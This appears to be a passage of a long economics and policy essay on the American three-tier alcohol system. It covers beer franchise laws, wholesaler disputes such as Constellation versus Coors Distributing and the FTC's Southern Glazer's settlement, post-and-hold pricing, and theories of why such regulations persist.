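Beer has no nationwide wholesaler, and about 3,000 firms distributed it in 2020, but a brewer's choice in any one place can be limited. Many local markets have two large wholesalers, one tied commercially to Anheuser-Busch InBev and the other to Molson Coors. The Brewers Association told the Treasury Department that in such areas the two hold at least 90 percent of the market. Reyes, one of the largest wholesale groups, had more than 37 facilities across seven states and the District of Columbia.

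The two leading brewers are still powerful, with about 65 percent of national beer revenue in 2021, but most of the others are tiny. Of the 6,406 breweries counted in 2020, more than 90 percent made fewer than 15,000 barrels. A wholesaler may have good reason to fear Anheuser-Busch InBev, but it has little to fear from a brewery that makes 1,000 barrels a year and supplies a very small share of its sales.

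The original argument therefore still justifies protecting wholesalers from large suppliers, but not giving them the same protection from small ones. Some states have recognised this. According to Sorini's survey, Arkansas exempted breweries making fewer than 30,000 barrels. Illinois let a supplier leave if it accounted for no more than 10 percent of the wholesaler's business, although the supplier still had to pay compensation.

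Large wholesalers also create a problem that the early laws did not address. A brewer might use the same wholesaler in two states and be unhappy with its work in only one. The Treasury Department warned that the wholesaler could discourage the brewer from dropping it there by threatening worse service in the other state.

### Constellation and Coors Distributing

In September 2026, Constellation told Coors Distributing Company, its wholesaler in Denver, that it would leave within 30 days. *Coors Distributing Co. Is Fighting for Its Life* (Dave Infante, 2026) reports that Mark Anthony Group, another big supplier, did the same less than two weeks later.

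Coors Distributing went to court, alleging that two suppliers had broken Colorado's arbitration laws by ending decades-long agreements without cause, according to Law360's *Coors Urges Colo. Judge To Stop Suppliers' Contract Exits*. *Coors Distributing Argues Constellation Termination Presents 'Substantial Threat' to Biz* (Kendall, 2026) reports that Coors Distributing told an October hearing that Constellation's departure was a "substantial threat" to its business, and that Constellation called the dispute a "classic money damages case". The difference mattered because courts are usually reluctant to block a termination if money could make up for the harm.

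Later that month, Judge Adam Espinosa barred Constellation from leaving the contract before the two companies had gone to arbitration. His ruling appears to rest on the contract itself rather than on Colorado's franchise law. Law360's *Colo. Judge Blocks Coors' Supplier From Exiting Contract* traces the arbitration requirement to the companies' 18-year-old agreement.

Colorado's franchise law was also fairly weak when Sorini surveyed it. A brewer could leave a wholesaler without cause on 90 days' written notice, as long as it sent copies to its wholesalers in other states that had the same agreement. Constellation gave only 30 days. If those terms still apply, the law might have delayed Constellation's exit but probably would not have prevented it.

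Constellation appealed the order in November. Two further rulings favoured Coors Distributing, according to Jessica Infante's *Judge Rejects Constellation Brands’ Appeal to Permit CDC Termination* (2026). The order blocks Constellation's exit only until arbitration.

The wholesaler in this case belongs to Molson Coors, a brewer that competes with Constellation. Although it is not a small family firm, the departures put its future in doubt, which supports the wholesalers' claim that losing major brands can be ruinous. The case also shows that a wholesaler can win protection by contract, without a franchise law. A company as large as Constellation can negotiate over such a clause, but the Asheville brewery would be subject to North Carolina's statute whatever it negotiated.

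### Southern Glazer's and the small shops

In December 2024 the FTC sued Southern Glazer's, accusing it of giving chains such as Walmart, Kroger and Total Wine discounts that smaller shops could not get, even when the stores were a few blocks apart. The agency sued under the Robinson-Patman Act, a rarely enforced 1936 law that allows sellers to charge large buyers less if the difference reflects real cost savings.

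The two sides announced a settlement on October 2, 2026, but it still needed a judge's approval. It would run for six years and cover sales to the five largest chains in 26 states. Twice a year, an independent monitor would check detailed records to compare what the company charges a chain and a nearby independent shop for the same product at about the same time.

According to Shanken News Daily's *Southern Glazer's, FTC Settlement Terms Announced* (2026), Southern Glazer's can resolve a price gap that is too large by paying the shop one and a half times the difference. One trigger is recurring discrimination worth more than $5,000 over twelve months. A shop that had paid $6,000 too much over the year would receive $9,000.

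The company admitted no wrongdoing and said it expected no "material changes to our business or pricing practices". Salniker (2026) points out in *FTC Settlement With Southern Glazer's A 'Narrow' Fix For Price Discrimination* that the order may not prohibit the pricing that led to the lawsuit. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had not initially supported the case and thought the company could justify most of its price differences by cost.

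The settlement therefore does not establish that Southern Glazer's abused its position. Large chains may also have demanded the discounts, in which case the prices would reflect their bargaining power as much as the wholesaler's. But the federal government was trying to protect small local businesses from a wholesaler, whereas the franchise laws assume that the wholesaler is the small local business in need of protection.

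## What does the alcohol system cost, and does it still protect the public?

Rules that shield wholesalers from competition tend to raise prices. Higher prices can also protect the public, because people usually drink less when alcohol costs more. Whether the rules are worthwhile for the public depends on how much less people drink, who receives the extra money, and whether a tax could reduce drinking just as well.

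### A markup and a tax compared

Suppose demand for a drink is P = 100 − Q, where P is the retail price of a case in dollars and Q is the number of cases sold. Each case costs $20 to supply. If one company with no competitors makes the drink and sells it to the public, its profit is (P − 20) × (100 − P). Profit is highest at a price of $60, when the company sells 40 cases and earns $1,600.

Now suppose the law splits this business between a monopoly wholesaler and a monopoly retailer. The wholesaler gets each case for $20 and charges the retailer W. The retailer's most profitable price is halfway between W and $100, so it buys (100 − W) ÷ 2 cases. The wholesaler earns (W − 20) × (100 − W) ÷ 2, which is highest when W is $60. The retailer then charges $80 and sells 20 cases. Each firm adds a markup without counting the sales the other loses as a result, so together they earn less than the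 single company did, and buyers pay more. Economists call this double marginalisation.

The state could reach the same price by leaving the single company alone and taxing it $40 a case.

| | One company | Separate wholesaler and retailer | One company, taxed $40 a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail price | $60 | $80 | $80 |
| Cases sold | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Wholesaler's profit | none | $800 | none |
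| Profit of the firm that sells to the public | $1,600 | $400 | $400 |
| Tax revenue | none | none | $800 |

If the drink causes harm, halving its sales may be worth the higher price. The separate wholesaler and the tax both halve sales, but the $800 goes to the public only under the tax.

The example makes the tax look better than it is because it assumes that distribution costs nothing. Somebody has to pay for trucks, warehouses and sales staff, whether or not the law requires a wholesaler. If these cost $10 a case, the wholesaler charges $65 and sells 17.5 cases. Its margin is $45 a case, but $10 of that covers distribution, so the state could collect at most $612.50 at the same retail price. If distribution costs took up the whole margin, there would be no rent to tax.

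The example also gives each firm a monopoly, whereas real wholesalers compete to some extent. Firms can sometimes avoid the double markup with a quantity discount or a fixed fee, although some states ban such discounts. And the example has only one product, which matters a great deal.

### Where the money goes in Connecticut

*The Cost of Curbing Externalities with Market Power* (Conlon and Rao, 2024) studies spirits in Connecticut, where a post-and-hold rule fixes wholesalers' prices for a month at a time. It combines shipment data with the prices that distillers and wholesalers filed with the state between 2007 and 2013. A typical litre sold in shops for a little under $20. The wholesaler's margin was $3.97, the distiller's was $3.07 and the retailer's was $2.71, while state excise tax was $1.42.

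As many as four wholesalers sold the same bottle, yet their prices moved almost in lockstep, even when the distiller's price hadn't changed. One would expect this from the rule's incentives. In theory, matching can sustain any price between the wholesalers' cost and the monopoly price. But Conlon and Rao show that only the monopoly price remains once firms rule out strategies that never do better than an alternative and sometimes do worse.

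The $3.97 includes distribution costs, but a comparison with Massachusetts suggests it also includes rent. Massachusetts stopped enforcing its post-and-hold rule in 1998. Its spirits cost about $1.90 a litre less than Connecticut's in 2013, and lower excise tax explained only 35 cents of the difference. The two states may differ in other ways, so the remaining $1.55 is only a rough guide to the rent.

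Connecticut drinkers paid about $1.45 a litre more than their neighbours for a discount vodka, but $3.64 more for a premium one. Wholesalers take the largest margins on bottles whose buyers are least deterred by higher prices. Although Connecticut is one of the richest states, its residents bought relatively more discount vodka and less premium vodka than people in Massachusetts.

In a shop with hundreds of bottles, a tax on alcohol adds the same amount to every litre of the same strength, while the wholesaler's markup adds most to the price of better products. A drinker who responds by switching from an expensive vodka to a cheap one still takes in about the same amount of alcohol, but enjoys it less. The one-product example, where the tax and the markup had the same effect on buyers, is misleading on this point.

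Conlon and Rao used a demand model to simulate replacing both the rule and the state's existing excise tax with a flat tax. A tax of $5.52 a litre would leave the total alcohol people drink as spirits unchanged. That is close to the $5.39 that the wholesaler's average margin and the existing tax already added to the price. Cheap bottles would cost more and expensive ones less, and most of the wholesaler's margin would go to the state.

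A higher tax, based on alcohol content, could reduce consumption by nearly 13 percent without making buyers worse off as a group. The state would collect about $180 million more a year, almost four times its current revenue. The paper's abstract gives lower figures, with consumption falling 10 to 11 percent and revenue tripling.

These results assume that competition would eliminate the wholesaler's margin. Conlon and Rao tested this by adding $1 a litre for the real cost of wholesaling. The tax that left buyers no worse off fell from $6.50 to $5.47 a litre, and revenue fell by almost exactly $1 a litre, but the effect on drinking hardly changed. In another test, they let distillers raise their prices after the wholesalers' margin disappeared. Distillers' profits rose by 29 percent at the expense of tax revenue, and consumption still fell by nearly 12 percent. So the case for a tax still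 holds with realistic distribution costs, but the state would earn less from it.

Poorer households would have reason to object to the tax. When Conlon and Rao set it to reduce consumption by 10 percent, households with incomes above $100,000 gained and every other income group lost. The state could return some of the money by cutting other taxes, but people who regularly buy the cheapest vodka would probably still lose.

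### Do post-and-hold rules reduce drinking?

Cooper and Wright (2012) compared states over time and estimated that post-and-hold rules reduce alcohol consumption by 2 to 8 percent. They found no measurable effect on drunk-driving accidents or underage drinking. Saffer and Gehrsitz (2016) used the same approach with new data and different statistical specifications, and found no persuasive evidence that the rules affect consumption.

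Part of the disagreement concerns Massachusetts. Cooper and Wright treated the state's rule as ending in 1998, when a federal court struck it down. Saffer and Gehrsitz relied on a federal catalogue that still listed the rule. Conlon and Rao asked the state's alcohol regulator, whose general counsel said the provision remains on the books but nobody enforces it. Wholesalers must still post prices but needn't hold them.

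One state can affect the results of this kind of study because few states have dropped post-and-hold rules. Conlon and Rao extended Cooper and Wright's analysis with Massachusetts classified correctly and also found lower sales under the rules. But Saffer and Gehrsitz changed more than the classification of Massachusetts, so the error may not explain the whole disagreement.

Conlon and Rao's simulation gives a much larger effect. If Connecticut ended its rule and left its tax unchanged, the amount of alcohol drunk as spirits would rise by 84 percent. This figure covers only spirits, so a beer drinker's switch to whiskey counts as an increase, and it assumes perfect competition among wholesalers. It is also hard to reconcile with another estimate from the same model, that spirits sales fall by about half a percent for each 1 percent rise in price. Wholesalers' margins averaged 23 percent of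 their prices. With that price response, removing the margins would raise sales by roughly 12 to 15 percent.

The comparison of actual states is the better guide to how much the rules reduce drinking, and it suggests a small reduction at most. A small reduction could still prevent some accidents without showing up in state statistics, so Cooper and Wright's result doesn't prove that the rules have no health benefit. But it does mean that the rules' defenders lack direct evidence of one.

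Another argument for post-and-hold rules is that they help small shops, since every retailer pays the same posted price. Conlon and Rao found that the number of liquor shops and liquor shop workers grew in states that ended the rules.

### Exclusive territories

Exclusive territories encourage wholesalers to promote a brand, but they reduce the pressure on wholesalers to keep prices low. Economists have tested which effect is larger since at least 1993 (Sass and Saurman), and their results conflict.

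*Mandated exclusive territories* (2001) supports the wholesalers. It covers beer consumption in 48 states over ten years and corrects for other possible differences between states that require exclusive territories and states that don't. After that correction, compulsory territories raised consumption by 3 to 11 percent. This suggests that wholesalers served customers better or promoted beer more, but it counts against the argument that territories limit drinking.

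Voluntary exclusive territories had a similar effect in Indiana, which banned them from 1979 to 2002. *Exclusive Territories and Efficiency* (Burgdorf 2021) found that brewers adopted them once the ban ended. Beer sales then rose significantly, prices rose only modestly, and local advertising increased.

The results were less favourable in Wisconsin, which passed a franchise law in 2004 and made exclusive territories compulsory in January 2006. Burgdorf (2016), in *Essays on Mandated Vertical Restraints*, used scanner data from chain grocery stores to compare Wisconsin's prices with those in several control groups. Craft beer prices rose by 2.3 to 3.4 percent after the franchise law and by another 3.3 to 3.9 percent after the territories became compulsory. The second increase was larger for beer from Wisconsin craft brewers. The estimated effect on sales depended on the control group, so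 the study doesn't establish whether people drank less.

The results in Indiana and Wisconsin may differ because Indiana brewers could use exclusive territories where they helped sales and avoid them elsewhere, while Wisconsin required them of every brewer. Wisconsin imposed that requirement less than two years after making it harder for brewers to leave a wholesaler that performed badly. This explanation doesn't fit the 48-state study, which found higher consumption under compulsory territories. But the study measured total beer consumption using data from before 2001, when craft beer was a tiny part of the market, and the price increases in Wisconsin were for craft beer.

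### Franchise laws and missing breweries

The evidence against franchise laws is stronger, at least for small brewers. Burgdorf estimated that in states that restricted brewers from delivering their own beer, franchise laws reduced the net number of new breweries by about 0.5 per million people a year. This is a large effect, since the average across all states was 0.95. States that passed a franchise law had not begun to diverge from the others before it passed, which makes it more likely that the law caused the change.

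Adding up these effects, Burgdorf calculated that the country would have had 3,057 more breweries in 2016 without franchise laws, an increase of 43 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 555 to 5,559, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Craft production would have been an estimated 24 percent higher, but this estimate is much weaker because its confidence interval includes zero. The production data also record where brewers made the beer, not where people drank it.

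The case of Michigan's Bell's Brewery shows how a franchise law can keep beer off the shelves. In 2006 its Chicago wholesaler planned to sell another firm the right to distribute Bell's beer, and Bell's feared that the new firm would neglect its beer. According to Burgdorf, Bell's stopped selling in Illinois because leaving the state was one of the few lawful ways to end the contract. Illinois had accounted for more than 10 percent of its sales. Bell's returned nearly two years later, after the wholesaler had lost its licence.

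Wholesalers reply that without franchise laws, large brewers would force them to drop small ones. Asker (2018), in *Diagnosing Foreclosure due to Exclusive Dealing*, used data from the Illinois alcohol regulator to test for a related danger, that brewers could shut rivals out of the market through exclusive dealing, in which a wholesaler agrees to carry only one brewer's beer. Asker found no sign of this and concluded that government intervention would most likely leave people worse off.

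This weakens the wholesalers' argument but does not refute it. Illinois has had a franchise law since 1982, and that law may have limited what large brewers could demand. Burgdorf's comparison is more informative because it includes states with and without franchise laws, and it also counts against the wholesalers' argument.

### Taxes, tainted drink and promotion

Defenders of the three tiers also point to benefits that don't depend on high prices, such as easier tax collection. Most states collect their excise tax on spirits from wholesalers, according to Conlon and Rao. A state has far fewer wholesalers than shops to audit, and a wholesaler within its borders is easier to pursue than a distiller in Scotland.

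The federal government, however, collects its own tax from distillers and importers without relying on wholesalers. A state could similarly require anyone who ships alcohol to its retailers to hold a licence, file records and post a bond against unpaid tax. The state would have more accounts to check, and might find it harder to enforce the rules against distant sellers. But this system would not require exclusive territories, posted prices or a limit on the brewer's right to change wholesalers.

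Traceability works in much the same way. If a batch of spirits is contaminated, a wholesaler's invoices show which shops received it. A shop that must buy from licensed wholesalers also has less opportunity to stock bootleg liquor. Both protections come from licences and invoices, and a licensed brewery that delivers its own beer can keep the same records.

State laws differ enough to test whether a separate wholesaler is necessary. Burgdorf counted eighteen states, including New York, California and Pennsylvania, that let brewers deliver beer to retailers with no limit that would matter to a craft brewery. If compulsory wholesalers were essential to collecting tax or keeping beer safe, these states should have more unpaid tax and more tainted beer. Defenders of the requirement would need to show that these problems are in fact worse there.

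Virginia belonged to this group for sixty years. Burgdorf quotes the state's original brewery licence of 1933, which allowed a brewer to sell and deliver beer to retailers. The legislature removed that right in 1993, so the rule that Virginia beer must go through a wholesaler came decades after the emergency that supposedly explains it.

The last of these benefits is that the system restrains promotion. Tied-house rules stop a brewer from paying a bar to promote its beer. But the rules that protect wholesalers can increase promotion. In Indiana, exclusive territories led to more beer advertising because wholesalers could keep the sales it produced.

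### State shops are a different case

The best public health evidence concerns who runs the shops. The Community Guide, a collection of evidence reviews for American public health agencies, links privatising alcohol retail to higher sales. This supports the argument in *Toward Liquor Control* that private shopkeepers, unlike salaried clerks, have a reason to sell more. An essay on Utah published by the Center for Alcohol Policy likewise argues that state sale removes the incentive to open more shops or sell to minors.

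Washington State's experience suggests why retail matters so much. After a 2011 ballot measure ended the state's monopoly on spirits, prices rose, but people bought more. Conlon and Rao report that some economists attribute this to the wider choice of products in private shops, and others to people being able to buy spirits with their groceries. Either explanation would mean that availability mattered more than price.

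A private wholesaler has little control over how easily people can buy alcohol. It doesn't decide how many shops open, how late they stay open or whether they check customers' ages, and it earns more when shops sell more. Evidence that state shops limit drinking can therefore justify limits on the number and hours of private shops, but not a private wholesale tier. A licence state can impose those limits without protecting wholesalers.

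Pennsylvania's state monopoly applies the same percentage markup to every bottle of spirits. Earlier research cited by Conlon and Rao found that this markup was higher than the one that would raise the most revenue, so the state gave up some money and reduced drinking, whether or not it intended to. Miravete, Seim and Thurk (2018), in *One Markup to Rule Them All*, found that the uniform markup implicitly subsidises poorer and less educated residents, compared with markups that vary with demand. Pennsylvania also places more shops in rural areas and fewer in cities than a profit-seeking company would, so a monopoly does not reduce access everywhere.

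### Who pays for the arguments

Much of the public case for the three-tier system comes from people who earn a living from it. The National Beer Wholesalers Association argues that franchise laws made the craft beer boom possible, and it represents the firms those laws protect. Beer wholesalers also help fund the Center for Alcohol Policy. On the other side, the Brewers Association represents small brewers who want to pay less to leave their wholesalers.

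The academic critics are more independent, but they have connections too. Conlon and Rao state that no party to the lawsuit over Connecticut's rule, or to any other case, paid them. They got their shipment data from the Distilled Spirits Council, whose distiller members could profit if wholesalers' margins fell. Burgdorf wrote the study of brewery openings as an economist at the Justice Department's antitrust division, though the paper presents Burgdorf's own views. The division had joined the FTC in criticising a proposed franchise law in California. These connections don't make the estimates wrong. The wholesalers' claim about craft beer deserves less weight mainly because Burgdorf tested it and found the opposite.

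### Which rules still do their original job

The ban on tied houses still has a clear connection to its purpose, since a brewer that owned many of a town's bars could keep rivals out of them. The ban doesn't depend on requiring brewers to sell through wholesalers. Burgdorf notes that even states where brewers may deliver their own beer keep them out of retailing, with exceptions such as brewpubs and sales at the brewery.

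A tax on alcohol content is a better way to reduce drinking than a protected markup, because it raises the price of the cheapest alcohol by the largest percentage and the money goes to the public. Another option is a minimum price per unit of alcohol, which Scotland has adopted. A minimum price is not an effective way to raise revenue, but Conlon and Rao estimated that it could cut the alcohol Connecticut residents drink as spirits by a quarter without making buyers as a group worse off.

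A single tax rate may also be too crude. The British Academy's *Designing alcohol taxes* describes a hypothetical country where heavy drinkers drink only wine and light drinkers, who harm nobody, drink only beer. Taxing only wine there would reduce harm without taxing the beer drinkers. Real drinking habits don't divide so neatly, but a legislature that knew which drinks the heaviest drinkers chose could tax those at higher rates. Cooper and Wright recommended targeting the harm directly, with lower alcohol limits for drivers and zero-tolerance laws for young drivers.

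Franchise laws are the hardest to defend on public grounds, since few of them mention temperance and they seem to have held back new breweries. Their legitimate aim is to stop a powerful supplier from taking a market that a wholesaler paid to build. A state could achieve that by making the supplier repay recent investments that the wholesaler hasn't recovered. This would cost the supplier much less than the full market value of a brand that its own beer made popular.

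The reformers of 1933 also wanted to put bootleggers out of business, and worried that high taxes would help bootleggers compete. But an illegal seller can avoid a wholesaler's markup as well as a tax, so replacing the markup with a tax wouldn't necessarily make smuggling more attractive. Conlon and Rao suggest that some Connecticut residents already avoid their state's markup by driving to Massachusetts, where they can save $9 on a bottle of Grey Goose.

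## Why do such rules outlast their reasons?

Many states keep franchise laws and post-and-hold rules, although there is little evidence that either protects the public. Social scientists have several explanations for why rules like these last. They developed most of these explanations by studying other subjects, such as oil quotas, taxis and pollution controls, and each fits some parts of alcohol law better than others.

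### Few winners, many losers

In 2013 spirits cost roughly $1.55 a litre more in Connecticut than in Massachusetts, after allowing for tax. A household that bought ten litres a year paid $15.50 more. If the whole difference was extra profit for wholesalers, one that sold a million litres gained $1.55 million. The household had almost no reason to learn about the post-and-hold rule, while the wholesaler could profitably hire a lobbyist to defend it.

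Even people with a lot to gain may fail to organise. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that when a group shares a benefit, each member would rather let the others provide it. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, points out that a favourable law is this kind of benefit. Every wholesaler enjoys it, including those that gave nothing to the campaign. According to ProMarket (2021), the economist George Stigler concluded from Olson's work that a compact group of producers will overcome this problem more easily than consumers.

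Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argues that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Stigler expected industries to prefer limits on new competitors over cash subsidies, because subsidies would attract new firms to share them. He also expected industries to want the state's help in fixing prices. Alcohol wholesalers have both kinds of help, since exclusive territories keep rivals from selling the same brand there and post-and-hold rules discourage price cuts.

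Stigler also thought organised opponents could delay or block such laws. For example, states with a lot of livestock, where farmers had reason to resist higher fees, licensed vets later. But this evidence was weak. He studied when states first licensed eleven occupations, and more than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant.

Wholesalers won beer franchise laws even though, on this reasoning, brewers should have been able to stop them. Few breweries were left by the late 1970s, and the laws directly limited what they could do. Stigler noted that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, which may help explain the wholesalers' success. When the federal government shared out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily oil use, and the largest received 3.8 percent. State legislators may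 likewise have cared more about a wholesaler in their own district than about a brewer in another state.

Nearly all states have a franchise law for beer and most have none for spirits, even though wholesaling is more concentrated in wine and spirits than in beer. This fits poorly with Stigler's guess that a more concentrated industry could put more money into a campaign for legislation.

Large wholesalers may not need these laws, since a distiller can't easily replace a company that operates in most of the country. Or the laws may have kept beer wholesalers small by making it hard for brewers to move their brands to a bigger firm. Both explanations are plausible, but someone who knew only Stigler's theory would probably have expected the laws to favor spirits wholesalers over beer wholesalers.

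### Bootleggers and Baptists

Legislators rarely defend a law by saying it enriches an industry. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how public arguments and private interests combine to support regulation. Its example is the law that closes bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support it because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support it because it shuts their legal competitors for a day.

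In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle argued that lasting social regulation needs both bootleggers and Baptists. The Baptists provide a respectable reason for the law and watch for violations, while the bootleggers provide money. The two groups support the same law for different purposes. A ban on drinking at home on Sundays might please some Baptists, but the bootleggers would lose their customers.

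The same split can affect the details of a rule. In 1977 Congress required new coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers to clean their smoke, even if they burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did eastern producers of dirty coal. A limit on emissions would have let power companies buy cleaner western coal instead.

Temperance reformers and firms that disliked price competition both supported price posting for alcohol in 1933. A choice between a tax and a protected markup would now separate the two groups. Someone who only wanted people to drink less could accept either, but a wholesaler would lose money under the tax.

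Franchise laws are harder to explain this way. The stated purposes of North Carolina's law don't include reducing drinking. Its supporters could reasonably say that protecting local firms from giant brewers is a moral cause too, but if any public-spirited argument counts, nearly every law has its Baptists and the theory is almost impossible to disprove.

Yandle expected some of these alliances to break up. New technology, population shifts, changing costs or better information can lead a protected firm to oppose the rules that protect it. AT&T's telephone monopoly, for instance, came with limits that kept it out of newer and more promising businesses. Wholesalers have had less reason to change sides because beer still has to be delivered by truck.

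### What a licence is worth

Tullock (1975) argued in *The Transitional Gains Trap* that many industries with government protection don't seem especially profitable because the price of entering them has risen to absorb the gain from protection.

Suppose a state limits the number of wholesale licences and gives one away. The licence earns its owner $100,000 a year above a normal return. If investors can get 8 percent elsewhere and expect the rule to last forever, they will pay the first owner $1.25 million ($100,000 ÷ 0.08) for the licence.

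The second owner collects the extra $100,000 a year, but this is only an 8 percent return on $1.25 million. If the state repeals the rule, the licence becomes worthless and the second owner loses the whole $1.25 million, while the first owner keeps the windfall. *Is Tullock Correct about Sunday Closing Laws?* (Moorhouse, 1984) quotes Tullock's observation that later owners "usually will be injured by cancellation of the original gift."

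So wholesalers may fight hard for a rule without making unusual profits from it. Customers pay the higher prices whoever owns the licence, so modest profits don't show that the rule is harmless.

The state could compensate the second owner. Suppose the rule costs customers $120,000 a year, of which $100,000 goes to the licence holder and the other $20,000 is the value they lose by buying less. At a discount rate of 8 percent, repeal is worth $1.5 million to customers. They could repay the $1.25 million the owner paid for the licence and still be $250,000 better off.

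But raising the money for compensation through taxes has its own costs, and promising compensation makes the next protected licence a safer investment. Without that promise, buyers who expected a 5 percent chance of repeal each year would pay only about $769,000 for a licence and earn 13 percent a year until repeal. Compensating them as well would pay them twice for the same risk. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, observes that virtually all legal reform creates losses for some people who acted under the old rules. A government that compensated all of them could afford very few reforms.

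A cheaper option is to announce repeal well in advance. *Avoid Traps with Adam Smith and Gordon Tullock* (AdamSmithWorks, 2023) quotes Smith's view that governments should remove tariffs "slowly, gradually, and after a very long warning". If the state announced repeal ten years ahead, the second owner would still collect ten years of extra income, worth about $671,000 on the day of the announcement, and the owner's loss would fall to about $579,000. But wholesalers might spend those ten years trying to get the repeal cancelled.

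A ban on selling licences can prevent some of this. If nobody has paid $1.25 million for a licence, repeal ends a windfall but doesn't wipe out anyone's purchase price, so the case for compensation is much weaker. The ban also has to cover sales of companies that hold licences, because the price of such a company will include the value of its licence.

People can also lose from repeal without having bought anything. Tullock (1986), in *Transitional Gains and Transfers*, used state universities as an example. The first graduates gained because degrees were scarce, but more students enrolled until a degree paid no better than going straight to work. Students could not sell their places, but those halfway through a course would still have lost out if the university had closed. A firm that spends $1 million to qualify for a licence is in a similar position. The state might reasonably repay some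 of that cost without replacing the firm's future rents.

North Carolina's beer law comes close to Tullock's example because it makes a small brewery pay market value to take back its distribution rights. If the state abolished those rights, a wholesaler that had bought them from another firm for $200,000 would have a real grievance, while one that had received them free would mostly lose a windfall, apart from whatever it had spent building up the brand.

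Tullock's idea that protected firms earn only normal returns is harder to test on Connecticut's spirits wholesalers. Their large margins don't settle the question, because margins don't account for what the present owners paid for their businesses. An owner who paid a high enough price could have large margins and still earn only a normal return.

Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, concludes that the harm from restrictive licensing is usually irreversible. There are exceptions, since Massachusetts stopped enforcing its post-and-hold rule and Tennessee lost its residency rule. Tullock advised against creating such traps, which is most useful advice for a government that hasn't yet issued the licences.

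### The cost of changing course

People invest in licences under a set of rules, but they also build warehouses, write contracts, train staff and design taxes. Pierson uses "path dependence" for processes in which each step in one direction makes it harder to turn back.

Pierson illustrates this with an urn that contains one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next rises from one half to two thirds. After a second red ball it is three quarters. The hundredth draw barely changes the mixture. The proportions eventually settle at a level that nobody could have predicted at the start and that depends heavily on the first few draws.

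Institutions can work in a similar way for four reasons, which Pierson adapts from economists' studies of technology:

- Setting up an alternative is expensive.
- People become skilled at using the existing arrangement.
- The arrangement becomes more useful as other people adapt to it.
- People back the option they expect to win.

Politics also makes rules harder to reverse. Those in power can change the rules to strengthen their own position, and legislators often make laws difficult to repeal because they expect their opponents to hold office one day. The downsides of a change also tend to come before the benefits. Ronald Reagan's budget director reportedly refused to work on Social Security's long-term finances because they were "some other guy's problem."

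Alcohol law has some of these features. States faced similar problems in 1933 but made different choices, and many of the differences remain; some states still run liquor shops. Once a state required brewers to use wholesalers, the wholesalers had businesses to protect and could ask for further rights. Virginia's nonprofit wholesaler for small brewers also looks like an attempt to avoid rebuilding the whole system.

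Yet Virginia let brewers deliver beer to retailers for sixty years before ending the practice in 1993. By Pierson's argument, six decades of contracts and habits should have made that right difficult to remove. Path dependence doesn't explain why small brewers lost the right, though it may explain why they now struggle to get it back.

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis objected more broadly that harmful lock-in should be rare, because investors should be willing to finance a better option and wait for the profits. Pierson replies that nobody can patent a better public institution and collect the returns. Governments can sometimes make everyone switch at once, as Britain did when it adopted metric measurements, but Pierson expects this to be rare when switching is expensive.

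### What a crisis leaves behind

Higgs (2009), in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, explains how emergencies enlarge government. In normal times, competing proposals block each other. A crisis ends this deadlock because frightened people demand action, and interest groups accept one another's plans in return for getting their own.

Many of these plans predate the crisis. The Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, for instance, consisted mostly of subsidy schemes that farm lobbies had wanted for years. When the crisis ends, the government gives up only some of its new powers.

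Higgs calls this a ratchet and measures it against the growth that would have happened anyway. Suppose an index of government power starts at 100 and would have reached 110 without a crisis. If it rises to 140 during the crisis and then falls to 120, the lasting effect of the crisis is the 10 points above 110.

The federal liquor codes followed this pattern, since Congress made some of their rules permanent in 1935 and dropped others. But Repeal is an odd case for Higgs's argument because it replaced a national ban with regulation, which in one important respect reduced government control over alcohol.

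Higgs's ratchet also can't explain why wholesalers gained more protection over time, though it helps explain why some rules from the 1930s remain. States passed franchise laws decades after Repeal, and Wisconsin made exclusive territories compulsory in 2006. Wholesalers won these protections through ordinary legislation, without an emergency to help it pass.

### Do voters want the rules?

A rule may also last because people like it. Voters may want limits on alcohol sales, sympathise with local businesses or distrust large brewers. They may also dislike the alternative. The households that were worse off under Conlon and Rao's simulated tax, for example, could reasonably prefer Connecticut's current system.

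Stigler thought voters would reject oil import quotas if they understood them and could vote on them directly. Voters' silence about a rule doesn't show whether they support it, because people who approve of it and people who have never heard of it behave in much the same way. Referendums are better evidence. Washington State's voters ended the state monopoly on spirits in 2011, so at least one well-known part of an alcohol system had lost majority support.

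Public support could well explain why limits on shops and bars survive, since shoppers notice who runs the liquor shop. It is a less convincing explanation for a franchise law clause that gives a wholesaler 45 days to correct its mistakes, because few shoppers ever encounter such a law.

A rule can also have support from both private interests and the public. Yandle credits the economist Sam Peltzman with showing that no interest group gets everything it wants, because regulators have to balance competing demands. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of drug approval. Requiring companies to prove that new drugs are safe and effective may benefit patients on balance, but large companies can afford the process much more easily than small ones.

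### How to prove capture

Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's 1971 article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though people now closely associate the two. Researchers have since looked for capture in many industries. According to *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), these researchers have mostly found correlations, so it is difficult to establish whether capture happened or how far it went.

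A correlation between a rule and an industry's interests doesn't prove capture, because the public may want the same rule. The ban on tied houses may benefit independent bar owners, but it also benefits drinkers who want a choice of beer. To separate capture from ordinary influence, Carpenter and Moss want evidence showing what the public interest required, that the rule moved away from it and towards the industry's interests, and that the industry's actions caused the move. They add in *Conclusion* that capture varies "in both degree and kind", so the answer will often be more complicated than yes or no.

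Franchise laws meet part of this standard. Burgdorf found that they reduced the number of new breweries, which suggests that they harmed the public, and North Carolina's wholesalers helped negotiate changes to their own law. But the legislature also had a legitimate aim, protecting wholesalers' investments, and might have passed much the same law without any lobbying. Franchise laws are probably the best candidate for capture in the three-tier system, but the evidence doesn't prove it.

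### Can agencies still change their rules?

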